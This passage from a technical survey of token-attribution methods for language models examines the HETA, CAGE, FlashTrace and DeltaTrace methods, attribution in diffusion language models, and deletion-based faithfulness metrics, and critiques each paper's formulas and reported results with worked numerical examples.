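- "1947": 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.30
- "in": 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45

HETA then multiplies each token's share by the size of its value vector and divides each product by their sum. If the sizes are 1.8, 4.5 and 1.0, the products are 0.45, 1.35 and 0.45, and the gate values are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

HETA sums over all of a model's heads and layers. Pramanik and colleagues give no explicit formula for dividing a multi-layer path among individual heads, so two programmers could implement the gate differently.

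### Curvature from random signs

The Hessian contains the second derivative of the target's log-probability with respect to every pair of numbers in the input embeddings. With 512 tokens and 4,096 numbers per embedding, it has about 4.4 trillion entries, too many to compute or store.

HETA uses Hessian-vector products instead. The product $Hr$ gives the rate at which the gradient changes when the input moves in the direction $r$. Software can compute it without building $H$, by taking the dot product of the gradient with $r$ and differentiating the result. For each token, HETA sets every number in that token's part of $r$ to +1 or −1 at random and everything else to 0. It repeats this $m$ times and averages:

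$$S_i \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \big\lVert \Pi_i H\, (\Pi_i r_k) \big\rVert_1.$$

Here $\Pi_i$ keeps only the entries that belong to token $i$, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up their absolute values.

Suppose the embedding of "1947" has just two numbers, and the part of the Hessian for those two is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The signs (1, 1) give the vector (−0.5, 0.1), with a size of 0.6. The signs (1, −1) give (−1.5, 0.9), with a size of 2.4. The other two choices of sign repeat these sizes, so the average is 1.5. Let the curvature scores of "1931" and "in" be 1.0 and 0.5.

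### Masking and the combined score

To mask a token, HETA replaces its embedding with zeros, an average embedding or a special placeholder. Suppose masking "1947" changes the probabilities of the three years as removing the repairs sentence did in the earlier KL divergence example, and masking "1931" changes them as removing the opening sentence did. Masking "in" changes them from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13. The last column of the table shows how much the target's log-probability falls in each case.

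| Token | Gate | Curvature | KL divergence | HETA score | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1931" | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| "1947" | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.99 | 1.05 | 3.50 |
| "in" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

HETA correctly ranks "1947" first. It also ranks "1931" above "in", although "1931" made the target less likely and "in" made it more likely. All three components are nonnegative because Pramanik and colleagues set out to produce nonnegative scores. An editor could therefore mistake a sentence that made the false date less likely for one of its causes.

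The scores are also less specific to the target than the notation implies. If the editor asked about "1931" as a possible next token instead of "1947", both columns would stay the same, because the gate depends only on the target's position and the KL divergence compares whole distributions. The prompt token "1947" would still have by far the largest gate and KL divergence, even though it mainly makes "1931" less likely.

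Only the curvature term can differ between the two targets, and one option in HETA removes that difference. For numerical stability, Pramanik and colleagues sometimes replace the Hessian with a Gauss–Newton or Fisher approximation. Up to sign, the standard form of this approximation is the matrix used in Fisher Scope, with $W$ replaced by the derivatives of the logits with respect to the input embeddings. This matrix doesn't depend on the target, so HETA then gives the same map for every candidate token.

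### Runtime and memory

Pramanik and colleagues describe three ways to reduce the cost:

- The low-rank version keeps only the 64 strongest directions of curvature for each token. A full block for a 4,096-number embedding has about 16.8 million entries, while 64 directions take about 262,000 numbers.
- The windowed version splits the text into 512-token windows that overlap by half, and scores the tokens of each window separately.
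- The layer-subset version computes curvature in only a few of the layers, four for the smaller models and six for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. The Hessian in the formula concerns the input embeddings, which do not belong to any layer, so this version presumably treats the vectors entering the chosen layers as the input.

The measurements for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, cover 1,000 examples of 1,024 tokens:

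| Version | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 455 s | 53.2 GB |
| Low-rank | 330 s | 41.6 GB |
| Four layers | 305 s | 39.9 GB |
| Windows | 295 s | 34.1 GB |
| Low-rank with windows | 245 s | 31.7 GB |

The experiments use the last version by default. It cuts the time by 46% and the memory by 40%, with a small loss on a deletion test. For texts of 2,048 tokens, the time falls from 1,280 to 610 seconds. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that it is still slower on very long texts than methods that use only attention or only gradients. They add that windows can miss interactions between distant passages, and that the low-rank version works well only if a few directions account for most of the curvature.

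These timings are hard to reconcile with the algorithm. Masking every token separately takes one forward pass per token, or about a million passes for the 1,000 examples. Finishing in 455 seconds would require more than 2,200 passes a second. At roughly 12 billion arithmetic operations per token, the required speed is dozens of times the peak of the single A100 GPU used in the experiments, even if the software reuses the calculations for the text before each masked token. The paper also reports the same 455 seconds for 512-token examples, which should take much less time.

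The memory figures are also questionable. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 takes up 140 GB at the usual 16 bits per parameter, but the reported peak is 74.5 GB for full HETA and 49.7 GB for the default version. The second figure would require fewer than six bits per parameter, or moving part of the model off the GPU, and Pramanik and colleagues mention neither. Anyone planning to use HETA would do well to measure its resource use on their own hardware.

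### Targets of several tokens

For a span of $K$ tokens, HETA computes a separate score for each target token and adds them up:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_{\text{span}}(x_i) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} M_{T+k}[i]\,\big(\beta\, S_i^{(T+k)} + \gamma\, I_i^{(T+k)}\big).$$

Pramanik and colleagues present this as attribution of the span's joint log-probability, but the formula adds the absolute values of the target tokens' curvatures, so opposite signs don't cancel as they do in the joint log-probability. If a source's curvature is +1 for one target token and −1 for the next, the joint log-probability has zero curvature, but the formula gives 2.

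Adding absolute values does have the advantage that opposing effects don't cancel. In the Captum example, the city's signed effects on the three hobbies nearly cancelled, but their absolute values add up to 2.23. An unsigned total would therefore show that the city mattered, though not that it favoured golf over the other two.

One masked pass returns the predictions at every position, so the KL terms for a whole span take little more computation than those for one token. The curvature terms, however, need a separate Hessian for each target token, because each token has its own log-probability. Pramanik and colleagues say that span attribution reuses the same Hessian blocks, but they also say that computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of target tokens, which is more plausible.

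The computation still adds up for long outputs. Pan, Liu and colleagues point out in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* that attributing a sequence token by token takes a number of operations that grows with the square of its length. They also warn that intermediate reasoning tokens absorb credit that should reach the original input. HETA can have this problem because its gate always sums to one. For the second token of an answer, the first is already a source, and any share it receives leaves less for the prompt.

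### Does curvature find what gradients miss?

The main argument for the Hessian is that a source can matter even where the gradient is close to zero. This is true at some points. For example, $f = x^2$ has a slope of 0 at $x = 0$ but a second derivative of 2, which shows that moving $x$ changes $f$. However, the examples in the HETA paper come from flat regions, where the second derivative is also zero, as in the ReLU example.

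The other example, $f(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$, is smooth. Its slope is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and its second derivative is $\sigma(z)\,(1 - \sigma(z))$, which is always smaller than the slope. For the move from $z = -6$ to $z = 2$, the straight-line forecast is a rise of 0.02. Adding the curvature term increases the forecast to only 0.10, while the actual rise is 2.12.

Pramanik and colleagues support their case with the second-order Taylor expansion, in which a gradient term and a Hessian term add up to the whole change in $f$. The expansion takes the Hessian at an unspecified point between the old input and the new one, but HETA computes it at the actual input. To account for the rise of 2.12, the second derivative would have to be about 27 times its value at $z = -6$.

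The same difficulty arises in real predictions. If only two tokens are possible and the target's logit leads by $d$, the target's log-probability is $-\log(1 + e^{-d})$, the same curve turned upside down and reversed. Its second derivatives with respect to the input are

$$\nabla^2 \log p = (1-p)\,\nabla^2 d \;-\; p(1-p)\,\nabla d\,\nabla d^\top.$$

Both terms contain the factor $1 - p$, which also shrinks the gradient when the model is nearly certain, so the curvature becomes small in the same cases as the gradient it is meant to supplement.

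Masking works better in these cases because it compares the outputs at two points and doesn't depend on the shape of the function near either of them. But the mask must still move the input out of the flat region. In the ReLU example, both inputs are already zero, so replacing one with zero changes nothing.

HETA's terms all fail when the context is redundant. If two sentences each state the answer, as in the earlier example, the first and second derivatives are both zero, and masking one sentence changes nothing. HETA therefore gives both sentences a score of zero, as leave-one-out does.

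HETA scored lower in ablation experiments without the curvature term, so the term may still help for reasons other than those the paper gives.

### The estimator and its definition

Pramanik and colleagues define curvature differently in the appendix and in the algorithm. The appendix adds up the absolute values of all the Hessian entries in a token's rows, including those that pair it with other tokens. The algorithm uses only the entries that pair the token with itself.

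For $f = x_1 x_2$, the two inputs matter only in combination. The second derivative with respect to either input alone is 0, and the mixed derivative is 1. The appendix's definition gives each input a curvature of 1, but the algorithm gives each 0. The algorithm therefore misses the kind of interaction that the paper gives as a reason for using the Hessian.

Correcting this would take hardly any extra computation, because the product $H(\Pi_i r_k)$ already contains entries for every other token, which the estimator discards in its last step. *Hessian Sets*, a method for image classifiers, uses the Hessian to find pairs of features that matter together.

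Random signs also fail to recover the appendix's quantity within a token's own block. In the two-number example, the absolute values of the entries add up to 2.4, but the estimate averages 1.5 because positive and negative terms partly cancel. The gap widens with longer embeddings. For a row of 4,096 entries of equal size, the estimate would be about one eightieth of the sum of their absolute values.

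If every token's curvature shrank by the same factor, the tokens' ranking by curvature would not change, but the KL term would count for more in the combined score. The balance between the two terms already depends on the arbitrary scale of the model's embeddings. Doubling all the embeddings and halving them again before the first layer leaves the predictions and KL divergences unchanged, but cuts every curvature score to a quarter. Setting $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5 therefore gives the two terms different relative weights in different models.

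### Scores that average instead of adding up

The gate values sum to one, so the total of the HETA scores is a weighted average of the terms in brackets. In the three-token example, this total is 1.22. If masking all three tokens lowers the target's probability to 0.01, its log-probability falls by 4.20, more than three times the total score.

The appendix nevertheless states that the scores approximately add up to this fall in log-probability when tokens interact little. If ten tokens don't interact and masking each one lowers the log-probability by 1, masking all ten lowers it by 10. With a KL divergence of 1, a curvature of zero and a gate of 0.1 for every token, each token scores 0.05 and the total is 0.5. With twenty such tokens, the fall would be 20, but the total would still be 0.5.

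Scores from one input can still rank its tokens. Comparing scores across inputs is riskier because the gate is divided among more tokens in a long document than in a short prompt.

### A gate that rarely closes

Pramanik and colleagues say the gate restricts credit to tokens with a causal path to the target. They prove that a token with a gate of zero gets a score of zero, which follows directly from multiplying by the gate. The result rarely applies, because softmax gives every earlier token at least a little attention. The only tokens without a path come after the target, and these cannot receive credit anyway.

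In practice, the gate reduces the scores of irrelevant tokens without removing them. These small shares can add up in a long document. For example, 1,000 irrelevant tokens, each with a gate of 0.0005, together hold half of the total. Zhang and colleagues found that seven popular saliency methods consistently gave irrelevant text a noticeable share of the credit, and that the error grew with the length of the input.

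The gate can also rank one token above another whose masking changes the prediction far more. Suppose that masking one token gives a KL divergence of 2.0 and its gate is 0.02, while masking another gives 0.1 and its gate is 0.5. Leaving curvature aside, the first token scores 0.02 and the second 0.025, so the second ranks higher.

Splitting a text into windows creates a further problem, because the algorithm rescales the gate to add up to one within each window. If one window has 90% of the attention flow and a separate window has 10%, a token that supplies half the flow in its window gets a gate of 0.5 in either case, although the token in the first window supplies nine times as much. A text of 2,048 tokens has seven overlapping windows, and some may contain nothing relevant to the target. Texts of up to 512 tokens avoid the problem because they fit in a single window.

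In an appendix, Pramanik and colleagues address whether the gate reflects causal influence. They write that it combines attention rollout with Hessian-based sensitivity and so accounts for the feed-forward blocks. However, the gate's formula contains no Hessian term, and attention rollout omits the feed-forward blocks. Their intervention experiments offer better support, since HETA's rankings matched measured effects more closely with the gate than without it. They consider tracing influence through individual heads or circuits a separate task.

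### What the theorems establish

One theorem in the appendix gives an upper limit on HETA's error in reconstructing a change in log-probability. It starts from the error limit for gradients or for KL divergence, whichever is smaller, and subtracts amounts based on HETA's own terms. For small changes the result is impossible. Suppose one embedding moves by 0.1, the curvature is 1, the constant on the subtracted curvature term is 0.1, and the constant on the remainder is 1. The limit is then at most

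$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1)^2 - 0.1 \times 0.1 + (0.1)^3 = -0.004,$$

but an error cannot be less than zero. The proof assumes that giving a token more credit always brings the reconstruction closer to the true change, when too much credit creates an error of its own.

The theorem also assumes that each KL divergence is close to the fall in the target's log-probability when the token is masked. In the three-token example, the KL divergence is 1.99 and the fall is 3.50 for "1947", and they are 0.22 and −0.18 for "1931".

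A second theorem shows that HETA is the best combination of its components if the weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ minimise the reconstruction error. The same would be true of any least-squares fit, and it doesn't show whether the components are good. Pramanik and colleagues also didn't fit the weights this way in their experiments. They compared five pairs that add up to one and chose 0.5 for both. Both weights would have to be about 3.4 times as large to match the total change in the three-token example.

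The last result bounds the error from the low-rank and windowed approximations. The bound divides any shift in the predicted probabilities by the smallest probability the model gives to any token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that probability is at most 1/50,000, so a total shift of 0.01 allows an error of 250 in the weighted KL term. By comparison, the KL divergences in the example were all below 2.

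The low-rank part of the same limit uses the wrong factor to convert one measure of matrix size into another. It uses $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of an embedding, but each token has $d$ rows of $Td$ entries, so the factor should be $d\sqrt{T}$. For $T = 512$ tokens and $d = 4{,}096$, that is about 93,000 instead of 64. The approximations may still work well in practice, but the evidence for that comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

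## Influence that passes through the model's own output

A source's direct influence on a target is its effect with the generated prefix held fixed. Its total influence also includes effects that pass through that prefix, such as the opening sentence's effect on "1947" through the word "opened" in the bridge example.

The gap can be wide when a model writes out its reasoning. Suppose a prompt gives a ticket price of 12 euros, five travellers and a total discount of 10 euros. The model writes "The tickets cost 60 euros" and answers 50 some lines later. By then the 60 is in the model's own text, so removing the ticket price from the prompt may barely change the answer's probability.

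Pan and colleagues saw this pattern when they applied layer-wise relevance propagation to correct answers from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Reasoning tokens received about 80% of the credit, and over 90% when the reasoning was longer. The share of necessary prompt tokens that ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% to below 10%.

### How CAGE adds up the routes

Context Attribution via Graph Explanations (CAGE), which Walker and Ewetz published in December 2025, takes its scores from an existing method and combines them as follows:

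1. Score every generated token against all the tokens before it, in both the prompt and the generated text. Each generated token gets one row of a table.
2. Replace negative scores with zero.
3. Divide each row by its sum, so that it adds up to one. With rows of zeros for the prompt tokens, this gives a square matrix $A$.
4. Compute the total influence, $Y = A(I - A)^{-1}$.
5. Add up the rows of $Y$ that belong to the target, and keep the columns for the prompt.

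In a small example, the prompt has two tokens, P1 and P2, and the model generates two tokens, G1 and G2. If G1 has scores of 4 for P1 and 1 for P2, its normalised row is 0.8 and 0.2. If G2 has scores of 0.5 for P1, 1.5 for P2 and 3 for G1, its normalised row is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Source | Direct influence on G2 | Through G1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.58 |
| P2 | 0.3 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.42 |

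Direct influence ranks P2 first, and total influence ranks P1 first. The matrix formula does the same for outputs of any length, because

$$A(I-A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots,$$

where $A^2$ covers routes with one token in between, $A^3$ those with two, and so on. The series ends because every route runs forwards through a finite text.

The paper also writes the total as a single sum of each intermediate token's weight times that token's direct scores. Taken literally, this sum follows influence through only one intermediate token. If a third token, G3, drew only on G2, the sum would give P1 and P2 scores of 0.1 and 0.3, while the matrix formula would give 0.58 and 0.42. Implementations of CAGE should therefore use the matrix formula.

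Filling in the score table takes most of the computing time, but the table can then be reused for any target in the output. In their experiments, Walker and Ewetz save time by scoring whole sentences instead of tokens.

### Deletion tests and the probability they measure

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with a baseline that sums only the target's direct prompt scores. They replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text markers, highest-scoring first, and recorded the output's probability after each replacement. RISE is the area under the resulting curve. MAS also penalizes mismatches between the size of the scores and the fall in probability. Lower values are better on both metrics.

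CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in the main tables. The average gain was 11% on MoreHopQA, a dataset of multi-step questions, and on a task of listing facts from the prompt. It was 16% on arithmetic problems. The comparisons reuse the same examples and the two metrics are closely related, so they amount to far fewer than 80 independent tests. The gains also vary with the underlying method, as these RISE scores for Qwen3-8B on MoreHopQA show:

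| Underlying method | Direct scores | CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.383 | 0.369 |
| Sentence removal, KL divergence | 0.249 | 0.236 |
| ReAGent | 0.307 | 0.233 |
| Sentence removal, log-probability | 0.305 | 0.230 |

The choice of underlying method matters more here than whether CAGE is used. Every removal or replacement method does better with direct scores alone than Integrated Gradients does with CAGE.

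The interpretation of the results depends on which probability the test measured. Walker and Ewetz write that they measured the probability of generating the original output, which implies that the model re-scored existing text rather than writing a new answer. They don't specify whether "output" means the selected sentences or everything the model generated.

Suppose that, with the full prompt, the model writes a certain reasoning step with probability 0.9. It gives the answer with probability 0.95 after that step and 0.05 after the alternative. Removing a prompt sentence lowers the step's probability to 0.2 and changes nothing else.

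| Probability measured | Full prompt | Sentence removed | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, with the reasoning fixed | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Original reasoning and answer together | 0.855 | 0.19 | 1.50 |
| Answer, with new reasoning each time | 0.86 | 0.23 | 1.32 |

Only the last row measures the sentence's total influence on the answer. If the test had used the first row, CAGE should not have won so consistently. Direct scoring by sentence removal ranks sentences by the fall in that row, so its first deletion would cause the largest fall possible from removing one sentence. The results therefore suggest that the test re-scored the whole generation, with its text fixed.

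Later work is consistent with this. Pan and colleagues, who adapted several baselines from Walker and Ewetz's code, re-score the reasoning and answer together. *Tracing the Evidence* gives an explicit formula that averages the log-probability of every token in the original generation.

Re-scoring the whole text can credit a sentence that had no influence on the answer. If the answer in the example had a probability of 0.95 after either reasoning step, removing the sentence would have no total effect on the answer, but the fall for the reasoning and answer together would still be 1.50. A model whose answer does not depend on the reasoning it writes would produce this result.

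It also makes the comparison uneven when the target is only part of the output. Direct scores for the answer leave out prompt sentences that mainly affected the reasoning, but the test counts the reasoning too. A fairer baseline would add up the direct scores for every generated sentence. Without it, the tests show that CAGE finds prompt sentences that matter to the generation as a whole, but not that it correctly traces how they influence the answer.

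### The cost of linear, non-negative influence

CAGE multiplies scores along a route, which assumes that the answer draws on the sources of an intermediate sentence in the same proportions as that sentence did. Suppose the model writes "The red box weighs 5 kg", taking the colour from one prompt sentence and the weight from another, and then answers "5 kg". If the intermediate sentence draws equally on both prompt sentences and the answer draws only on the intermediate sentence, CAGE gives each prompt sentence a score of 0.5, although the colour was irrelevant to the answer.

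The same assumption weakens an example that Walker and Ewetz use to support CAGE. The model lists three facts from a prompt, and the target is the second and third. CAGE also credits the prompt sentence behind the first fact, and they interpret this as the model keeping track of what it has already used. But CAGE would credit that sentence whenever the first listed fact had any positive score for the later ones, whatever the reason.

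Removing negative scores causes a different problem. In the bridge example, the opening and repairs sentences scored 1.61 and −0.10 for "opened", and these scores become 1 and 0. For "1947", the two sentences scored −0.18 and 3.50. If "opened" itself scores 1.50 for "1947", the three scores become 0, 0.7 and 0.3. The opening sentence then gets a total of 0.3, all of it through "opened", and its direct effect against the false date is lost.

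Normalising the rows also means that the prompt's shares always add up to one for each target token, even if the model took 1947 entirely from its training data and every prompt score was close to zero before normalisation. The editor therefore can't use CAGE to determine whether the prompt was responsible, only how to divide the responsibility if it was.

Walker and Ewetz argue that both constraints keep the scores stable, since negative scores can flip sign from one step to the next and totals can grow out of control without normalisation. They tested this on 100 MoreHopQA questions with Qwen3-8B. With sentence removal, RISE was 0.186 for full CAGE, 0.212 without normalisation and 0.214 with neither constraint. With attention and Integrated Gradients, however, RISE was better without normalisation (0.346) than for full CAGE (0.351). The difference is tiny, but it doesn't support their statement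 that relaxing either constraint consistently makes the results worse.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs by avoiding the chain of generated tokens. It computes the log-probability of the whole response twice, once with the original prompt and once with the source tokens replaced by end-of-text markers. A single backward pass then divides the difference among those tokens using secant slopes, where a secant slope is the change in an operation's output divided by the change in its input. For $\log(1+e^z)$ between $z = -6$ and $z = 2$, the secant slope is 2.12/8 = 0.27, which recovers the full rise. The ordinary slope at $z = 2$ is 0.88 and would predict a rise of 7.0. Where two changing quantities multiply, each gets half of their joint effect. The scores add up to the measured difference, so users can sum them over a sentence or passage.

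With Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace did better on RISE than FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks. FlashTrace is Pan and colleagues' method for tracing influence back through the reasoning. On mathematics problems, DeltaTrace scored 0.232 and FlashTrace scored 0.349 (lower is better). FlashTrace was ahead on the three tasks that asked for several separate items. The test re-scored the full original response, which is also what DeltaTrace explains. DeltaTrace's success fits the earlier point that such tests do not require a method to trace how one generated token led to another.

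### Long reasoning and conversations

A table with a row for every generated token takes a lot of computation when the reasoning is thousands of tokens long. FlashTrace instead treats the answer as one combined target and divides the credit for it between the prompt and the reasoning. It then makes the reasoning tokens the next target, weighted by the credit they received. For G2 in the example above, this second pass gives the same 0.58 and 0.42 as CAGE.

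On longer reasoning chains, some credit never reaches the prompt. If 80% of the credit stays on reasoning tokens in each pass, the prompt receives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36% after two passes. Pan and colleagues nevertheless found one extra pass sufficient for their tasks. On MoreHopQA, FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds and scored 0.128 on RISE, where lower is better, while an exhaustive token-by-token version took 11.2 seconds and scored 0.116. Pan and colleagues describe the two as matching, although FlashTrace's score is about 10% worse.

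*Tracing the Evidence* applies almost the same matrix formula as CAGE to models that reason about images, but multiplies each route by a factor $\gamma$ for each of its steps. In one example, a police officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct attribution, 51st along the strongest route and 2nd when all routes were counted. Such rankings can depend on $\gamma$. In the example with P1 and P2, the method's scaling would put P2 back in first place for any $\gamma$ below about 0.44.

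*Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence through whole turns of a conversation between a user, an AI agent and its tools. AT2's tests had already treated written reasoning as a source, but did not trace it back to the prompt. On the TauBench dataset, *Tokengeist*'s tracing raised the share of labelled source turns found from 18% to 87% on average when attention or AT2 supplied the scores. It also raised the share from 39.8% to 76.5% for a scorer that compared only the meaning of the texts and used nothing from inside the model. Much of the gain may therefore come from how conversations build on earlier turns, which a reader could follow from the text alone.

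### Diffusion language models

All these methods rely on each token depending only on earlier ones. A masked diffusion language model starts with an output of blanks and fills them in over many denoising steps, in any order. A word near the end may appear first and influence words that come earlier in the text. An equivalent of CAGE would have to order tokens by the step at which they appeared rather than by their position.

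For these models, Nguyen separates three questions, each of which needs its own contract. The example is a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

| Setting | Score | Eligible sources |
|---|---|---|
| State-level | log-probability of an intermediate state, given the prompt and earlier states | prompt and earlier states |
| Denoising-stage | fall in the output's log-probability when one stage changes | stages |
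| Prompt-to-output | log-probability of the final output, given the prompt | prompt |

State-level attribution explains why a half-finished text looks as it does. Denoising-stage attribution finds where the model settled on "Paris". If disturbing one stage lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.95 to 0.20, that stage scores 1.56. Prompt-to-output attribution might attribute "Paris" mostly to "France" and "capital".

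Claims about stages and prompt-to-output claims also need different tests. To test a claim about stages, the analyst must disturb a stage and run the process to the end. Deleting words from the prompt does not test such a claim. Testing a prompt-to-output claim requires re-scoring the original output through the whole denoising process.

Integrated Gradients is also less erratic on such a model. On the base version of Steerling-8B, Nguyen found that the completeness residual fell from 26% at 128 steps to 18% at 256, without the swings seen in the mixture-of-experts model. Steerling fixes the order in which it fills the blanks at generation, so that order doesn't change along the attribution path.

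### Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients

Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, apply Integrated Gradients at a chosen layer and denoising step. Let $F_t$ be the log-probability at step $t$ of the output tokens the model has filled in so far. Let $a$ be the vectors at the chosen layer with the full prompt, and $a'$ the vectors with the prompt masked but the generated tokens unchanged. The attribution follows a straight line between them:

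$$(a-a') \odot \int_0^1 \nabla_a F_t\big(a' + \alpha(a-a')\big)\,d\alpha,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Adding up the entries at a position gives that token's score. Repeating the calculation across layers and steps shows where and when the prompt supports the output.

The scores add up to the prompt's effect on $F_t$ only when summed across all positions. Beyond the input layer, the vectors at generated positions already contain information from the prompt, so part of the prompt's effect is attributed to those positions. The partly finished text also already contains the tokens in $F_t$, so the scores measure how strongly the prompt supports keeping these tokens, which may differ from why the model first chose them.

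Aswal and Hudelot tested whether the scores add up correctly with 1,000 points along the path and found small errors, but their experiments use only 12. With 12 points, the same kind of sum overshoots by 8% for the product $x_1x_2$, and they don't report the error for their model at this setting.

The experiments use DiffuGPT-M, a 355-million-parameter model. One task was to classify whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The model answered "Yes" too often, with 91% accuracy when the meanings matched and 36% when they differed. Aswal and Hudelot tested whether the prompt influenced the two answers at different depths of the network. The average layer was 7.017 for "Yes" and 7.014 for "No", so depth is unlikely to explain the bias. The model's probabilities, which can be measured without an attribution method, showed that it reached "Yes" answers earlier than "No" answers.

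Another task required the model to follow a chain of facts to one of two options. The scores compared support for the right option with support for the wrong one. The share of positive support that went to facts on the correct chain was higher than expected from the number of those facts, by 0.150 when the model was right and 0.138 when it was wrong. Aswal and Hudelot conclude that errors come from how the model uses the facts, not from which facts it focuses on. There were only 69 wrong answers, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. The analysis also left out 145 of the 500 outputs because the model named the wrong subject or an option it hadn't been given.

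The last task was to fill in the third sentence of a five-sentence story. The model drew on both sides of the gap, with a slightly higher average total on the left (34.2) than on the right (32.5). Aswal and Hudelot report that reliance on the context strengthens late in the process, but the average total fell from 102 at the first step to 59 at step 45, then recovered only slightly, to 64 at step 63. The fall is hard to interpret because only 124 of the 1,000 stories had any filled-in tokens to score at the first step.

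Aswal and Hudelot recommend the method as a first check that takes little computation, before experiments that alter the model's internal states. It served that purpose best on the meaning task, because the scores there gave a clear reason to drop one hypothesis.

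## Testing attributions by perturbing the input

Most of the comparisons described so far test faithfulness by altering the input and measuring how the output changes. There are several such tests, and which method ranks highest can depend on the test used.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes tokens one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the target's probability after each step. An insertion test starts from a blank input and restores the tokens in the same order. Nguyen adds that both tests should alter only the eligible sources and measure the same score that the attribution explains.

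Suppose two methods rank four words of the bridge prompt by their importance to "1947". The table gives made-up probabilities of "1947" as the analyst deletes the words in each method's order.

| Order of deletion | Start | 1 gone | 2 gone | 3 gone | 4 gone | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1947", "repairs", "closed", "1931" | 0.665 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| "1931", "closed", "repairs", "1947" | 0.665 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

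The last column is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[p(X) - p(X_{\setminus k})\big],$$

where $X_{\setminus k}$ is the input without its $k$ highest-ranked tokens. AOPC depends only on the order of the tokens, so multiplying all of a method's scores by ten would not change it.

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models, introduced two measures that use a fixed selection of top tokens. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the target's probability when those tokens are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only those tokens remain, so lower is better. In the table, selecting just the word "1947" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.615. If that word alone gives the target a probability of 0.50, its sufficiency is 0.165. The two measures can conflict when the input is redundant. If two sentences each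 state the answer, selecting one of them gives perfect sufficiency but a comprehensiveness of zero.

Both measures depend on how many tokens the analyst selects. The usual remedy, described in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022), is to compute them for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results.

### Unnatural inputs and softer damage

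Deleting a prompt's key words leaves text unlike what the model was trained on. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, argue that a model probably processes such fragments differently from the full text, so its response to them may reveal little about the original prediction. They also object that deletion ignores the sizes of the scores, so a method that scores two words 0.9 and 0.1 gets the same result as one that scores them 0.5 and 0.4.

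Their alternative is to damage each token by an amount that depends on its score. In the sufficiency test, a token with a score of 0.3 keeps each number in its embedding with probability 0.3, and the rest become zero. In the comprehensiveness test, the same token keeps each number with probability 0.7. This method uses every score and needs no cut-off, but it only partly answers the objection about unnatural inputs, because an embedding with 70% of its numbers set to zero doesn't correspond to any word.

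Zhao and Aletras compared the soft metrics with the hard ones by counting how often each metric gave a real attribution method a better result than random scores. They used five attribution methods on text classifiers.

| Metric | Hard version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft versions did better, but only soft comprehensiveness beat the 0.5 that a coin flip would score, and only barely. Ties count as failures, which may explain some of the low scores. The metrics also ranked the methods differently. DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a blank input, did best on soft comprehensiveness and second worst on the hard version.

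### Deriving Soft-NS and Soft-NC

Soft-NS and Soft-NC are normalised versions of soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness, rescaled so that higher is better for both. Let $X'$ be the input after damage that mostly spares the high-scoring tokens, and define

$$S = 1 - \max\big(0,\; p(X) - p(X')\big).$$

Let $S_0$ be the same quantity when the whole input is zeros. Normalised sufficiency is $(S - S_0)/(1 - S_0)$, which is 0 if the remaining text supports the prediction no better than zeros do, and 1 if the prediction is no worse than with the full input.

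Zhao and Shan found that this works badly for language models. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, almost any damage can push the target's probability close to zero, and then every attribution method gets about the same result. They replaced the fall in probability with the Hellinger distance between the whole predicted distributions:

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_w \big(\sqrt{P(w)} - \sqrt{Q(w)}\big)^2}.$$

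This distance runs from 0 to 1. Write $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ for the distance from the original prediction when the high-scoring tokens mostly survive, $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ when they mostly disappear, and $\Delta_0$ for a blank input. Then $S = 1 - \Delta_{\text{keep}}$ and $S_0 = 1 - \Delta_0$, and substituting gives

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}.$$

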